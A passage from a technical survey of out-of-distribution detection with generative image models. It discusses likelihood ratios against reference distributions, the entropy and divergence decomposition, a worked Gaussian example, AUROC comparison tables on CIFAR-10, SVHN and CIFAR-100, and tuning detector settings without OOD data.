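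On this view, raw likelihood is also a likelihood ratio, with a constant as the reference distribution, and it fails on house numbers because a constant approximates their distribution poorly. Zhang and Wischik propose defining the "semantics" of a dataset as the features that the reference distribution lacks. With Tiny Images as the reference, the semantics of CIFAR-10 are whatever distinguishes it from web pictures in general. With PNG as the reference, they also include every regularity of photographs that PNG is too simple to exploit. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the likelihood-ratio test to each pixel's feature vector, using features from outlier-exposure images as the reference.

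### Methods that fit the framework poorly

Outlier exposure with the margin loss fine-tunes a generative model on reference images, but then thresholds only that model's likelihood. Formally, it still uses a constant in place of an out-of-distribution density. The reference images instead change the in-distribution density, which then describes the training data less accurately than it could.

Label entropy fits the framework only because Zhang and Wischik derived the stand-in distribution from the score. They know of no work on what that distribution looks like. Almost any score $s(x)$ that rises for out-of-distribution inputs can be made to fit in the same way. If the stand-in is proportional to $e^{s(x)}\,p_{in}(x)$, the log-ratio of stand-in to in-distribution density equals $s(x)$ plus a constant. Typicality and the variance across an ensemble could both be included this way, but we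 would understand them no better. The framework is informative only when we can describe the stand-in without mentioning the score, for example as "pictures from the web".

Context points fit poorly for another reason. They influence which models the approximate posterior contains, but their density is not part of the score. DiffPath thresholds the density of six path statistics, so its stand-in is constant in the coordinates given by those statistics, which the reference data helped to choose.

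### Entropy and divergence

The framework doesn't explain which stand-ins work. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer part of an answer by splitting the average log-likelihood into two terms. Let $P$ be the in-distribution source, $Q$ the OOD source with density $q$, and $M$ the model trained on data from $P$. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ gives

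$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_M(x)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p_M(x)}\right] = -H(Q) - D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

A detector needs the divergence, which measures how badly the model fits the foreign data. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the foreign data are and does not depend on the model. If $Q$ has much less entropy than $P$, images from $Q$ can have a higher average likelihood than images from $P$, even when the model fits $Q$ badly.

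The Glow measurements of Nalisnick and colleagues give rough sizes for the entropy and divergence terms. Their CIFAR-10 model uses 2.389 bits per dimension to encode images of house numbers, while a model trained on house numbers uses 2.057. Because a divergence is never negative, the entropy of the house-number images is at most 2.057. Their divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image, so the model fits them badly. But it uses 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test photographs. If we treat each model's figure on its own kind of data as the entropy, the photographs have 1.407 more bits of entropy per dimension than the house numbers. This outweighs the divergence of 0.332 and leaves the observed gap of 1.075.

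This split is only approximate, since each model's figure is an upper limit on the entropy, and PixelCNN's figure for the same photographs is only 3.14. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem made no such measurements because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They also concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, since a perfect model's divergence would be infinite on images that the CIFAR-10 source could never produce.

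A higher average log-likelihood for OOD inputs doesn't by itself mean that a random OOD input will usually outrank a random in-distribution one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often this happens. If the OOD average is higher by $\mu$, and the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, the probability is at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. For example, if both distributions are normal with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for in-distribution data and 0.1 for OOD data, then $\mu$ is 0.495 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 using natural logarithms. The bound is then negative and therefore uninformative. With 100 such independent coordinates, both $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ grow a hundredfold, and the bound rises to 0.98. Small differences in entropy per pixel can therefore cause OOD images to outrank in-distribution images in almost every comparison.

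### What a reference must satisfy

Subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference model $R$ removes the entropy, because the same $H(Q)$ appears in both averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log p_M(x) - \log p_R(x)\right] = D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) - D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The average score of a dataset now depends only on how much closer the data are to the in-distribution model than to the reference. The same formula holds for $P$, and the in-distribution average is higher exactly when

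$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M) - D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) > D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) - D_{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$$

Switching from in-distribution to foreign data must worsen the fit of the in-distribution model by more than it worsens the fit of the reference. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state a simpler requirement that, given a good in-distribution model, the reference should be about as close to the foreign data as to the in-distribution data, or closer. This is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since a reference that fits the foreign data somewhat worse than the in-distribution data can still work if the in-distribution model's fit worsens much more.

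*Resultant* (2024) examines when the ratio beats raw likelihood. Subtracting the reference log-likelihood widens the gap between the average scores of in-distribution and OOD data only if the reference model gives OOD data the higher average log-likelihood. The method does not guarantee this, and for models trained on house numbers, the condition fails whether the reference is PNG or a Tiny Images model.

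But this criterion concerns averages, and AUROC also depends on how widely the scores vary. The Tiny Images Glow assigns an average of 3.41 bits per dimension to CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.34 to house numbers. Subtracting its score from that of a Glow trained on house numbers therefore shrinks the average gap by 1.07, yet the AUROC rose from 0.983 to 1.000. The two Glow models rank images almost identically, so the subtraction also removes most of the variation from image to image, and the scores of the two datasets overlap less despite the smaller gap. PNG file sizes track Glow's scores less closely, so subtracting them leaves more of that variation.

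Reconstruction error in diffusion models can be split in a similar way, although it isn't a log-density. In the split that Javid and colleagues derived, the difficulty of denoising corresponds to the entropy, and the mismatch between denoisers corresponds to the divergence. By the same algebra, subtracting the error of a denoiser trained on reference data would cancel the difficulty.

### One in-distribution source, two kinds of foreign data

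The choice of reference distribution determines which OOD data a detector can find, as a small example shows. Suppose the in-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two OOD sources have the same mean, but one is narrow, with standard deviation 0.1, and the other is wide, with standard deviation 3. All densities are known exactly, so modelling errors don't affect the result.

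With a constant reference, the score falls as an input moves away from 0. A reference with standard deviation 3 produces the same ranking, since its log-ratio is

$$\log \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{ref}(x)} = \ln 3 - \frac{4}{9}x^2$$

A reference with standard deviation 0.1 gives $49.5\,x^2 - \ln 10$, which rises with distance and reverses the ranking.

If the score decreases with distance from 0, the AUROC on OOD data with standard deviation $s$ is the probability that an OOD input lies farther from 0 than an in-distribution one, which is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan s$. If the score increases with distance, the AUROC is $1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan s$.

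| Reference | Narrow OOD data | Wide OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.063 | 0.795 |
| Standard deviation 3 | 0.063 | 0.795 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.205 |
| Equal mixture of 0.1 and 3 | 0.920 | 0.747 |

The divergence condition predicts these reversals. The narrow data have a divergence of 1.81 from the in-distribution density. With the wide reference, the right side of the condition is 2.90 − 0.65 = 2.25, which is greater than 1.81, so the order is wrong. With the narrow reference, the right side is 0 − 47.2 = −47.2, which is less than 1.81, so the order is right.

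A mixture of the two references detects both kinds of input. Its density is 5.2 times the in-distribution density at the centre, falls to 0.18 times at a distance of 0.40, and exceeds 5.2 times again beyond 2.78. The detector therefore flags inputs that are either very close to the centre or far from it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, each reference alone gives the best possible detector for its own target, so the mixture must score slightly lower on both, by 0.017 on the narrow data and 0.048 on the wide.

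The mixture helps only with sources like those it contains. Suppose a third OOD source always produces 0.4 or −0.4. The mixture's score indicates familiarity most strongly almost exactly at these values, so its AUROC is practically zero, compared with 0.31 for the constant reference. Zhang and Wischik use "generalization" to mean a stand-in's ability to separate the training data from many different OOD test sets, and they leave it as an open question.

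A broad image collection resembles a mixture with very many components, and in high dimensions each added component could increase the bits needed per image only slightly. If one picture in a million belongs to some component, the mixture's density is at least a millionth of that component's density. An ideal reference model would therefore need at most 20 extra bits for such a picture, while the CIFAR-10 Glow needs at least 1,020 extra bits for a house number. Trained networks are far from this ideal. The Glow that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on Tiny Images needed about 860 more bits for a house number than a version fine-tuned on house numbers did.

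### The cases side by side

The table gives AUROC values with CIFAR-10 as the training data. "Extra model" means anything the score needs at test time besides one in-distribution model. The table leaves out detectors that use CIFAR-10's class labels.

| Score | Reference data | Extra model | OOD data used for tuning | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | None | None | None | 0.088 | 0.517 |
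| PixelCNN++ ratio | Mutated training images | Second PixelCNN++ | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.536 (later test) |
| Glow minus file length | None (PNG's built-in rules) | PNG compressor | None | 0.754 | 0.573 |
| Glow ratio | Tiny Images | Second Glow | None | 0.939 | 0.668 |
| PixelCNN++ likelihood, margin loss | Tiny Images as negatives | None | Separate OOD datasets | 0.758 | 0.685 |
| Glow ratio, outlier loss | Tiny Images, in both roles | Second Glow | Short manual search | 0.986 | 0.845 |
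| WAIC | None | Four more Glows | Only for its VAEs | 1.000 | 0.476 (later test) |
| DUO | Rotated and flipped in-distribution images | None | None | 0.986 | 0.876 |

The ranking in the SVHN column is unreliable because the experiments differ in much more than their reference data. Even the baseline AUROC, from raw likelihood, ranges from 0.064 in one group's Glow to 0.545 in the diffusion model of Javid and colleagues, where there is no reversal to correct.

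Results for the same method vary at least as much. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, WAIC scored 0.760 instead of 1.000, and the complexity correction, applied to a diffusion model, scored only 0.540. In later tests, the mutated reference also no longer improved results on SVHN. Most entries in the table come from the groups that proposed each method. The exceptions are the two marked as later tests and the PNG row.

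The data behind the figures also differ. Serrà and colleagues scored the model's training images as the in-distribution set, so the table uses the PNG results of Schirrmeister and colleagues instead. The three rows with Tiny Images have an advantage on CIFAR-100, which was drawn from that collection.

Copying numbers between papers can also introduce errors. In their comparison of AUROC values, Serrà and colleagues list 0.420 for the typicality test on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which would be worse than guessing. That number appears to be a detection rate instead, since the test caught 42% of two-image SVHN batches with about 1% false alarms. A test with those rates would normally have an AUROC above 0.7, and Javid and colleagues measured 0.714.

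Computing every score from the same trained network ensures that differences between the scores don't come from the choice of generative model. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* does this for recordings of brain activity, using one flow-matching architecture for its likelihood, DoSE and SITN scores. Methods that need a second model or special training are harder to compare in this way.

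### Tuning on foreign images

Almost every detector has settings, and researchers often choose them using images from another OOD dataset. Ren and colleagues report choosing the mutation rate this way. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the OpenOOD benchmark to study detectors that process a trained classifier's features. Performance varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of the detectors could change.

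They also tested three ways to tune without a given OOD dataset. The first uses images of Gaussian noise as simulated foreign data, and the second uses images like those in the training set with small adversarial changes. The third, their own method, leaves out some of the classifier's classes, trains a new classifier on the rest, and treats the omitted classes as foreign. It repeats this with different random choices of classes and picks the detector settings that work best on average. The user then applies those settings to the original classifier.

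The table shows three of their detectors, each using a CIFAR-10 classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD test data. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features, and VRA and PLF reshape the features before scoring them.

| Detector | Settings to choose | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on omitted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.718 | 0.857 | 0.862 |
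| PLF | 7 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.856 |

The choice of tuning data hardly affects KNN, but it changes VRA's AUROC by 0.144. Tuning on noise probably fails because it selects settings that detect noise, which is easy to detect anyway. The omitted classes are closer to CIFAR-100, so tuning on them has an advantage in this test. On larger images, Mondal and colleagues found that no tuning method was consistently best.

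The two detectors with several settings did somewhat better when tuned on OpenOOD's official tuning images than on omitted classes. On near-OOD data, VRA's average AUROC was 0.889 with the official images and 0.874 with omitted classes, and PLF's was 0.897 and 0.868, respectively. However, the official images come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies one of the two near-OOD test sets. The tuning and test images are different, but tuning can still pick up features common to that source, so part of the advantage may not carry over to other OOD data.

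*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) picks each detector's best setting separately for each type of OOD artefact, such as ink marks on pictures of skin. For some detectors it searches hundreds of settings. This treats the detectors equally and shows the best each can do, but a hospital that doesn't know which artefact will appear next can't choose settings this way.

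Li and colleagues show why good settings transfer poorly. They measured how far an image's features lay from those of ImageNet, using only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular OOD dataset from ImageNet. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for images of new object classes made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Choosing directions implicitly chooses a stand-in, which has the same drawback as in the Gaussian example.

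The best detector also changes with the in-distribution data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares five detectors built on models that relate images to text, and finds that the best one changes in 7 of 13 test settings. One detector, NegLabel, uses words from WordNet as its reference data. It works when those words cover the kind of out-of-distribution image in the test, but fails with CIFAR-like data.

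### Testing only the pairs where likelihood fails

Ren and colleagues reported image results only for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, two pairs where raw likelihood is higher for the out-of-distribution images. Schirrmeister and colleagues criticized this choice and noted that the complexity correction had also not been tested on pairs where raw likelihood works. Both corrections made detection worse on such pairs, for example with SVHN as the training data.

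On such pairs, a trivial detector does well. Reversing the raw likelihood, so that a high value marks an image as foreign, turns Glow's AUROC of 0.088 on SVHN into 0.912. That is close to the mutated reference's 0.931 and well above the PNG correction's 0.754. A rule that ignores CIFAR-10 altogether and flags images with small compressed files would reach 0.923. But when SVHN is the training data, the reversed likelihood scores only 0.017 on CIFAR-10. A high AUROC in one direction therefore does not prove that a detector has learned anything about its training data.

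Newer work tests a wider range of dataset pairs, including twelve in a comparison by Javid and colleagues. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on the role of entropy in the likelihood and shows that raising the entropy of OOD data can improve detection. It tests its method on ten pairs, including some on which raw likelihood already works well.

### Datasets that differ in more than content

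SVHN contains different objects from CIFAR-10, but its images are also smoother, so a detector can separate the two without recognizing any objects. PNG file length alone gives a simple measure of this problem. Serrà and colleagues report the following AUROC values for it, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. A value near 0 indicates as much separation as a value near 1.

| OOD images | File length alone |
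|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.000 |
| SVHN | 0.077 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 |
| CelebA | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.548 |

By this measure, CIFAR-100 is a much better test of content than SVHN. But its content is less clearly different from that of CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues note that CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. Some apparent errors on these datasets may therefore be reasonable answers. File length also doesn't capture differences such as blur from resizing.

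The same difficulty arises with larger images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* examines four datasets that researchers commonly use as OOD data for ImageNet, including collections of scenes and textures. It measures how closely each image matches ImageNet's class names. A threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images, so different labels evidently don't guarantee that two sets of images look different.

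A semantic shift is a change in the kind of object, while a covariate shift is a change in appearance that leaves the correct label the same. Li and colleagues argue that the two call for different responses. A medical classifier should ideally still work on scans from another hospital's machine, but it can't correctly label a disease that isn't among its classes. A reference model that cancels low-level features is suited to detecting a new disease but may hide a change of scanner. An AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN combines both shifts in one number. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead uses several statistics from a diffusion model's path to characterize the type of shift, so that a system could respond differently to each.
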